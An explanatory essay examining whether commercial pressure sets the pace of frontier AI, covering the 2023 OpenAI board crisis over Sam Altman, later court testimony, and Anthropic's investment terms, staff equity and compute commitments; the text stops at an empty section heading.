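# Who sets the pace of frontier AI: caution, money and shareholder pressure

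## What did Kevin Roose claim in 2023?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, do most of that work. People in the field call them labs, though all are businesses or parts of businesses. A lab sets its pace by deciding how fast to train new models, how long to test them and when to release them. Many researchers fear that the labs are moving too fast for anyone to control what they build. But the work costs billions of dollars, and most investors want a return.

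In November 2023 this conflict became public at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. That week Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, which the website Portside reprinted in full. He concluded that people who wanted to slow down such a valuable technology were unlikely to govern it for long. If he was right, the legal structures that labs have built to protect caution are mostly wasted effort.

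### OpenAI's structure before the firing

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the stated aim of advancing AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations did not cover the cost of computing, so in March 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff. Investors could earn a return only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). For the first round, the cap was 100 times the money invested, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. A cap that high limited only extraordinary returns and did little to weaken the profit motive.

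The nonprofit's board governed OpenAI's for-profit arm. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) traced the chain of command as it stood in 2023. The nonprofit owned a small company that ran OpenAI LP as its general partner and also managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49 percent. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board (The Fletcher School, *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*). Investors in the subsidiary accepted that it might never make a profit and was not obliged to try. They were also advised to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

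The directors therefore owed investors no profit and faced no shareholder vote. Their legal duty was to the charitable purpose, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was failing it. This arrangement changed in October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns). Ordinary shares replaced the capped stakes, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

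### The argument of the column

Roose described the five days as a fight between two visions of AI. In one, AI is a tool like the steam engine, electricity or the personal computer, and it could bring general prosperity and make a great deal of money for the businesses that harness it. In the other, AI is closer to an alien life form, which people must restrain and release with extreme caution in case it takes over and kills them. He called the sides Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan, and said Team Capitalism had won.

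In Roose's account, the losers belonged to an earlier period. The people who thought hard about AI around 2015 were academics, futurists and computer scientists, many with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Powerful AI was still a thought experiment, and they thought it natural to protect it from capitalism through bylaws and charters. By 2023 millions of people used AI every day, the largest technology companies were racing to build stronger systems, and other businesses were spending billions to use it.

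Roose then discussed OpenAI's board. Three of the directors who had voted against Altman had left: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur and researcher. The new board began with three members. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on. Roose also expected Microsoft to gain more influence.

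Roose allowed that cautious voices might remain on the board or join it later, but they would no longer have the old board's ability to shut the company down in an instant. Their views would count alongside those of executives and investors. He thought this was good news for Microsoft and for the thousands of businesses that had built on OpenAI's technology and did not want to change supplier in a hurry.

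Roose then argued more generally that the triumph of corporate interests was "perhaps" inevitable, because those who wanted to slow such a technology were unlikely to govern it over the long term, "not when so much money was at stake". He acknowledged two exceptions, which he classed as the last vestiges of the old era. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a form meant to insulate it from market pressure, and open-source developers were campaigning to keep AI out of corporate control.

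The column's assumption that the fight was about speed is weak. The board's stated reason was that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it, and Toner later denied that the directors had acted to slow OpenAI's work. Ezra Klein reported in The New York Times' *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess* that Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told staff the decision had nothing to do with safety practices. But Aprill and colleagues cite reporting that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. They also recall an earlier quarrel over a paper by Toner, which described how ChatGPT had pushed OpenAI's competitors to hurry or sidestep their safety reviews.

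This doubt damages Roose's story less than it might seem to, because a board that cannot enforce a dismissal over honesty could hardly enforce one over caution. The doubt does undermine the picture of two teams, one of which wanted to go slower and lost. D'Angelo fits that picture badly because he had voted to remove Altman and kept his seat.

### Three claims in one

The column reads as a single argument, but it contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

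1. Cautious people lost the power to stop development.
2. Money was the cause.
3. No legal structure will hold out against money for long.

The claim about lost power is the most concrete. Checking it requires finding out who can halt a training run or a release, on paper and in practice, and whether they have done so when it was expensive. Roose blurs the distinction between the nonprofit board, which kept its legal control over the company after November 2023, and the particular members who lost their seats. A later board with different members could in principle use the same authority. But the old board's authority, though formidable on paper, had failed the first time it was seriously used, so the cautious directors may never have really had the power they seemed to lose in November.

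It is harder to establish that money was the cause. That requires showing how money influenced the decision and asking whether the outcome would have been the same without it. Staff may have backed Altman because they stood to gain from a planned share sale, because they liked him, or because the board never properly explained itself. Aprill and colleagues lean towards the financial explanation, remarking that the employees' protest would have meant more had they not had an interest in a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Their suspicion is fair but unproven. The journalist Karen Hao, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, traced the crisis to the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier. She said there had always been drama at the company, but much less had been at stake. Her account fits Roose's, since ChatGPT made OpenAI so valuable, but it also fits the view that success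 made an old personal quarrel worse.

The claim about structures is the boldest, and Roose hedged it the most. Because he wrote "unlikely" and "over the long term", no single refusal by a lab to release a profitable model could refute him. The claim can be tested only by checking whether structures weaken as the sums grow. OpenAI's later reasoning supports him. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, written as OpenAI looked ahead to 2025, explained that investors wanted to back the company but "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity". According to The Fletcher School, the investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 did so on the condition that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit company. But OpenAI is only one company, and it kept its nonprofit in control, so its case is not enough to establish a general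 law about legal structures.

### Owners and rivals

"So much money at stake" covers at least two kinds of commercial pressure, which is any push on a lab's decisions that comes from money. Shareholder pressure comes from those who own a company's shares or may buy them, and it works through votes, lawsuits, the share price and the supply of new capital. Competitive pressure is the fear of losing customers, staff or a technical lead to a rival, and it affects a company regardless of who owns it. Roose mentions both investors whose preferences the new board would have to weigh and giant companies racing one another, but he doesn't distinguish between the two pressures.

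Two imaginary labs show why the difference matters. The first is owned by a charity that wants no dividend, but three rivals are about to release better models. The second has no rivals but belongs to impatient investors. Both have a reason to hurry. A trust, a cap on returns or a board with no financial stake might ease the pressure on the second lab, but would do little for the first, which needs its rivals to slow down too, by agreement or because a government requires it.

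OpenAI's founders foresaw pressure from both investors and rivals. They wrote caps on returns, voting rules and a priority for the mission into contracts that every investor signed. To avoid a competitive race with rivals, they only declared that OpenAI was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. This did not prevent a race. The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI* describes how Microsoft's $10 billion investment, less than two months after ChatGPT appeared, led Google, Amazon and others to speed up their own projects.

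The decisive threats at OpenAI in November 2023 came from its staff and Microsoft, although nobody outside the board had a vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why such groups have power. It starts from a theory of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in which public companies shed their social aims because directors fear a takeover and believe that they must maximise the share price. OpenAI was protected from those pressures, but it had paid its staff in equity and had given Microsoft, its supplier of computing power, a share of future profits. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by walking away.

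On the definitions above, November is a mixed case. The motive may well have been an owner's concern for the value of a stake, but the pressure on the board was competitive, since it faced losing its staff to another company. The two forces can also strengthen each other. Writing about the crisis in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, the analyst Ben Thompson wondered how long Google's founders and shareholders would tolerate the impression that Google was slower than Microsoft.

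### What others concluded at the time

Many commentators drew the same lesson as Roose, some of them before he did. Aspan (2023) stated it in the headline of *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, which goes on to say that the side with the money usually wins. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor wrote in Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again* that the affair was neither novel nor surprising, and that capital has usually prevailed when people disagreed about the future of an innovation. Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* made the strongest claim, that the nonprofit board was now wholly subordinate to Altman, and Altman to his financiers. That claim goes well beyond the article's evidence, which includes a nonvoting board seat for Microsoft.

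In *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson agreed about the outcome but were more specific about the cause. They blamed the profit motive as shaped by venture capital, which funds whatever grows fastest, even at a heavy loss. They argued that ordinary capitalism does not support such growth, and that OpenAI could afford it because Microsoft had taken the venture capitalists' place. If they are right, the source of the money matters as well as the amount.

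Thompson had published the opposite view a few days before the column, when it still looked as though Altman would move to Microsoft. He thought the board had done its job, since its charter did not require it to make money. It lost because it depended on Microsoft for both cash and computing, which left it no leverage, and it could not be independent without capital of its own. So far this supports Roose, who thought the investors' victory had removed a restraint. But Thompson inferred that the nonprofit form had been a mistake from the start, and that answering to shareholders restrains executives with messianic ambitions. Altman's lack of any equity in OpenAI made Thompson nervous rather than relieved.

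Others thought it too early for a verdict. The publisher Tim O'Reilly told The Christian Science Monitor that this was "an early skirmish in a war for the future". In the same article Lilly Irani, a professor of communication, granted that "money wins a lot" but objected that optimists and doomsayers were both ignoring who gets a say in how the technology is designed and used. *Ezra Klein on AI*, a blog post, quotes Klein as saying that the world was on a good track if AI developed gradually enough for regulators and courts to catch up.

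Aprill and colleagues noted, as the column does not, that a charity's assets remain bound to charitable purposes whoever sits on its board, and that the attorney general of Delaware, and possibly California's too, could go to court to protect them. They were not hopeful, because regulators had little money, the departed directors seemed unlikely to sue, and defending the mission against such incentives would be a "heroic task". But on this view a structure's strength depends partly on whether a public authority is willing to enforce it, so its failure in one boardroom does not show whether it would hold with state enforcement. Axios' *AI's destiny*, written in March 2024 when Altman regained his own board seat, predicted that nobody would be able to challenge him at OpenAI again. It also suggested that dangerous technologies fare better when governments and scientists are in charge, citing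 nuclear weapons as an encouraging example and fossil fuels as a discouraging one.

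## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove Sam Altman?

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that he thought this was important. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) pairs this remark with the philosopher Toby Ord's comment on what followed: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The board had the legal power to fire him and did so for five days, but it could not hold the company together without him.

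### Five days in November

The board had once had nine members, but three of Altman's allies had left and not been replaced. Of the remaining six, two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The other four were Sutskever and the independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year but had thought it hopeless while most directors were friendly with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

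On Thursday 16 November all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Together they held all the legal power. OpenAI (2023) announced the change the next day and said that its independent directors held no equity. Microsoft at first accepted the decision, telling reporters that it remained "committed to Mira and their team", according to O'Brien (2023). But employees were already leaving. The board had removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee, and he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted that three more people left that day, including the director of research.

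By Saturday the staff had a financial reason to worry. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. In such a sale, called a tender offer, outside investors buy existing shares from the staff, and the company receives nothing. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading this one at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the parties had expected to close it as soon as the following month.

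The board was free to explore handing OpenAI to a rival. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy about it", but the other directors were far more open to the idea, Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side.

On Sunday Altman returned to the office to negotiate. D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a new board, but Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him that his proposal would not work. Murati used her new position as chief executive to try to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The directors, whom nobody had the authority to overrule, responded by replacing her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. He was the second chief executive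 they had appointed in three days. They said they stood by their decision to remove Altman.

Late that night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues from OpenAI. This probably did more than anything else to weaken the board's position. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had pledged it as much as $13 billion. As Stratechery pointed out, Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence, including the source code and trained models. With OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could continue the work itself, and the board would be left in charge of a company that had lost its researchers and depended on a competitor for computing power.

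The staff letter began to circulate on Monday. Its signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman (text in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press (2023), which obtained a copy earlier in the day, could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever, who had just voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

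Among the investors, Thrive led an effort to bring Altman back, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit. Some funds explored a lawsuit, though a person at one of them could not say what form it would take. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined the board sending investors their capped returns and carrying on without them, and he thought they would have "no legal recourse" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

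Levine also explained why this did not help the board. In a passage that Aspan quoted, he wrote that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, but he added that the investors "have the money". The directors could keep controlling the legal entities for as long as they liked, but he saw little point in that if everyone had left to work for Altman at Microsoft.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, one of the directors, replied that it would be consistent. The staff complained about this answer in their letter, and Sutskever later confirmed it, remembering her words as even blunter. Her position was defensible, because a charity's duty is to its purpose and not to its subsidiary, but it was a terrible thing to tell the 770 people who worked for that subsidiary.

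On Monday night the board was still holding out, and was willing to test whether the staff would really leave. But Shear, whom it had appointed a day earlier, threatened to resign as well unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, whom only they could lawfully rehire, and to make way for a new board. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon set to continue, and it later closed at a valuation of $80 billion or more.

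### Was the quarrel about speed?

Most of the evidence suggests that the directors fired Altman for reasons other than slowing OpenAI down, so his return was not clearly a defeat for caution. Two days after faulting his candour, the directors added that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion and described their reasons accurately in public, but had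 acted in haste, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review's findings warrant caution. OpenAI gave charge of the review to Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back (OpenAI, 2023), and it never released the full report. The company was also trying to reassure customers and investors, so it had every reason to prefer an explanation about personal trust to one about unsafe products. Yet the summary has some credibility, since it confirms that the old board meant what it said about candour. People with no wish to protect Altman have also since agreed that speed was not the issue.

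### The evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Much of their testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competing lab. He sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and a federal court in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026. The board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 was only a side issue, but several people central to it testified under oath.

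Toner told the court there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed that his memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Altman denied being dishonest.

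In her recorded deposition, Murati said that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. She called her concerns "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). She came closest to criticising the pace of work in a list of complaints from September 2022, which was among the exhibits. She wrote that OpenAI tried to do everything and "do it fast", and that in Altman's view it "didn't matter" how the company reached its revenue target of $100 million. But she was asking for steadier priorities and clearer leadership, not a slower release schedule.

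The evidence against Altman is also thinner than the memo's 52 pages might suggest. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He repeated her stories about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs without checking them, and he did not speak to any of the other people OpenAI's lawyer asked him about. When pressed, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. When he testified, Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which may have made him readier to criticise the board. However, he did not withdraw the memo's main charge.

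Safety was still part of the quarrel, because several of Altman's alleged deceptions concerned safety checks. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an investigation of the firing by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In her account, Altman said that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. He also told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the same review, but the head lawyer denied saying this. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and nobody told the directors. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with the board.

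The GPT-4 Turbo charge also appears in Sutskever's memo, but under questioning he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Even if the allegations are broadly right, WilmerHale's finding can still stand, because the directors need not have thought any particular product dangerous. They had concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them. A board that cannot trust its chief executive has no sound way to decide whether to halt a release, since it learns about the risks mainly from him and his staff. thezvi calls it a false narrative that the firing was about AI safety. This looks right about the directors' motive, but it understates what was at stake for safety, and his own list of Altman's offences includes the incidents with the safety board.

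On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the finding has no bearing on whether the board was right to fire Altman.

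Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". That summer, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he intended to appeal. It also reported an appeal under way in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

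### Capital, silence or loyalty

The simplest explanation, which Roose and many others gave at the time, is that financial interests prevailed over the board. Time magazine attributed the outcome to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity.

But for three days investors achieved very little. The directors rejected terms backed by their largest investor, ignored the other investors and talked to a rival about a merger. The night before the letter came out, Murati texted Altman that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Microsoft also had less at stake than the other investors. Nadella said it would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft, which made his job offer more believable. Investors could fund jobs for the staff elsewhere, but they could not force the board to give in until the staff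 were willing to take those jobs.

One explanation for their willingness is that the board never gave them a reason to refuse. It dismissed a popular chief executive in a few vague sentences and then said almost nothing for two days. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", which suggests that nobody had planned for a revolt. In Hagey's account, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, the source of much of their evidence. They were counting on her support but did not get it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati has long disputed this version. Axios reported in March 2024 that she had accused the old board of making her a scapegoat and said she had given Altman her criticisms directly, sharing them with directors only when they asked.

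The board's silence probably explains why many employees signed, but it can't explain why Sutskever and Murati did. They were the two best-informed signatories and already knew the board's reasons. Sutskever had written the case against Altman, and Murati had supplied most of the material in it. By early Monday she was texting Altman that the board had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Sutskever said afterwards that he had acted to save the company from being destroyed, and Murati said she had acted to save it from a "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

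That danger came from employees' threat to leave. Once most of them expected their colleagues to go, staying made little sense for anyone, whatever they thought of Altman. A full explanation from the board on Friday might have kept the movement from starting, but by Monday it would probably have come too late.

Rivals made the danger worse because they, like OpenAI's owners, could influence its staff with money. Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers, and some of OpenAI's customers were approaching Anthropic and another competitor, Cohere. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Musk.

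The staff may also have been protecting their shares. The timing fits, since according to CNBC (2023), Altman's removal put the share sale at risk and his return cleared the way for it. But a signature on the letter doesn't show whether an employee admired Altman or wanted to sell shares before Christmas. The usual way to separate these motives would be to compare employees with large and small holdings, but 97 percent of the workforce signed, which leaves too few non-signers for a useful comparison. Some employees may also have signed under social pressure. The Irish Times reported that colleagues had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides, and he was probably not the only one.

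Asking people about their motives doesn't help much either. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, but his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. Brockman, whose side won, told the court his stake is now worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The suspicion Aprill and colleagues raised about the staff will probably never be confirmed or ruled out.

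### What this means for Roose's claims

The episode supports a modified version of Roose's claim about lost power. Directors who worried about AI lost their seats, and the board could not in practice use its power to dismiss the chief executive, on which all its other powers depended. But those directors were not trying to slow anything down when this happened. They lost a fight over whether a board could supervise the head of a lab at all, which matters more for the pace of AI than a dispute over one release would have.

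His claim that money was the cause is half right. Without Microsoft's offer, the staff would have had no single place to go, and without Microsoft's computers, OpenAI could not have carried on. So money explains why the revolt was so dangerous. It is much less certain that money also explains why the revolt began, given how badly the board handled its decision.

The claim that no legal structure can hold out for long has the least support, because this was only one test, by a board that had not secured the backing of its interim chief executive, its main supplier or its staff. A better-prepared board might have won. But investors also learned from the affair. That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he assured them that it could not. Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion to Roose's. In a 2024 Economist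 article, which Time quoted, they wrote that self-regulation without outside oversight would prove unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

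## How does money reach a lab's decisions?

OpenAI's investors had no vote in November 2023, and they could not sway the board until the staff were ready to leave. Commercial pressure often works like this, through people who have no formal power over a lab but can make its decisions hard to sustain. The pressure comes through four main channels: the conditions that investors attach to new money, staff pay in shares, contracts for computing capacity, and dependence on a few large customers and suppliers. How much each one matters depends on how long a lab could withstand it. Outsiders can now estimate this roughly for Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026.

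### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). It had already announced more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations (WTOP News, *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects*, 2025). Much of this was for Stargate, a data-centre project whose costs OpenAI expects to share with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI was not yet profitable in late 2025. It has postponed its own listing to 2027 and has not published full accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate its losses precisely or say how long it could sustain a pause.

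Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026) and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Tech Portal put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, up 47 percent on the previous quarter. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026).

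Most of the $104 billion net loss for the nine months is an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, which counts as a loss for Anthropic under accounting rules (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). The business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used over the same period, according to the research site Sacra. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion, as thezvi observed.

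### Conditions on new investment

A lab that will soon need more capital has to consider what its investors want. Investors can refuse to fund the lab, or they can write their demands into the terms. In 2024, OpenAI's backers tied their $6.6 billion investment to its restructuring. In 2025, SoftBank attached a similar condition to its planned investment of up to $40 billion, which would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI met that deadline.

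None of these terms required OpenAI to train or release anything faster. But removing the cap on returns made speed more valuable to investors. OpenAI's executives also wanted the change, so the terms may have affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself.

Anthropic has accepted a term that bears more directly on pace. It leases computing equipment from Broadcom, which makes Google's specialised AI chips. A March 2026 deal lets Anthropic pay some of the rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), a summary of a Fortune report, the notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price.

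On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost about $1.7 billion a year, and conversion at the discount would give Broadcom shares worth about $49 billion (both figures are calculated from the terms). A long pause in sales could cause Anthropic to miss the conditions, so slowing down could cost it money under the contract. That cost would be modest for a company of this size, and Anthropic may never issue the notes.

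Other lenders tie their money to hardware. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that it can draw on as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and that expires thirty months after the company's public listing. Anthropic has argued that selling shares to the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. That is plausible, but going public would also make Anthropic accountable to shareholders for its share price.

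### Staff pay in shares

Labs give staff much of their pay in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. When a decision lowers the share price, the people who must carry it out lose money. They can object or leave, and executives who hold shares may hesitate to make such a decision even before anyone objects. The best-documented case is OpenAI's staff revolt of 2023, though the employees' motives remain uncertain.

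The sums at Anthropic are larger. It had 1.77 billion options outstanding before the listing and had set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new staff plan. A 10 percent fall from the offer price of $83 would take $8.30 off each share, or about $14.7 billion off the value of the outstanding options. Spread evenly over Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, that is $2.8 million each, though real holdings are surely much less equal. This estimate assumes that current staff hold all the options and can exercise them at well below the market price.

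The rules on selling shares tie this pressure to particular dates. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and they may sell more in stages that follow Anthropic's earnings announcements, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. A pause announced shortly before one of those dates would hurt staff financially just as they became free to sell.

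Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering but have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026)). The pledge weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, but donors who think the money will save lives still have a reason to want more of it. People who are already very rich may also mind a loss less. Staff equity is therefore an uncertain guide to how anyone at Anthropic would vote on a pause.

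### Compute commitments

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not the lab uses it. Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, because suppliers need time to build data centres and fill them with chips, so it must guess how much it will be selling by then. If it pauses in the meantime, it still has to pay. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic said in a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

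Published totals for these commitments vary widely because they cover different things:

- About $450 billion was the Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud computing agreements alone.
- Reuters took $518 billion from a confidential draft of the prospectus that covered six partners.
- The New York Times reached $807 billion by adding up the contracts listed in the October prospectus, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Some of those contracts state a minimum payment and others a maximum.
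- Anthropic itself gave a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

The last figure, which is the one to use, covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027 (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). About half the total, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, and much of the rest runs to 2045. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed dollar amounts, mostly for more Google chips.

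How much of this Anthropic could avoid depends on the contract. The amounts below come from IBTimes UK's reporting on the prospectus. The terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which is based on the October version.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic end the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Only on default |
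| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Rarely, but it pays only for delivered capacity |
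| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

The SpaceXAI contract offers substantial flexibility because it would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, while the Google, Amazon and Broadcom contracts offer almost none.

Anthropic also has to grow to pay for these contracts. After the first year, about $381 billion falls due over three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is only $68 billion. Even without any pause, Anthropic's present sales would not cover the computing it has ordered. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending.

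### Customers and suppliers

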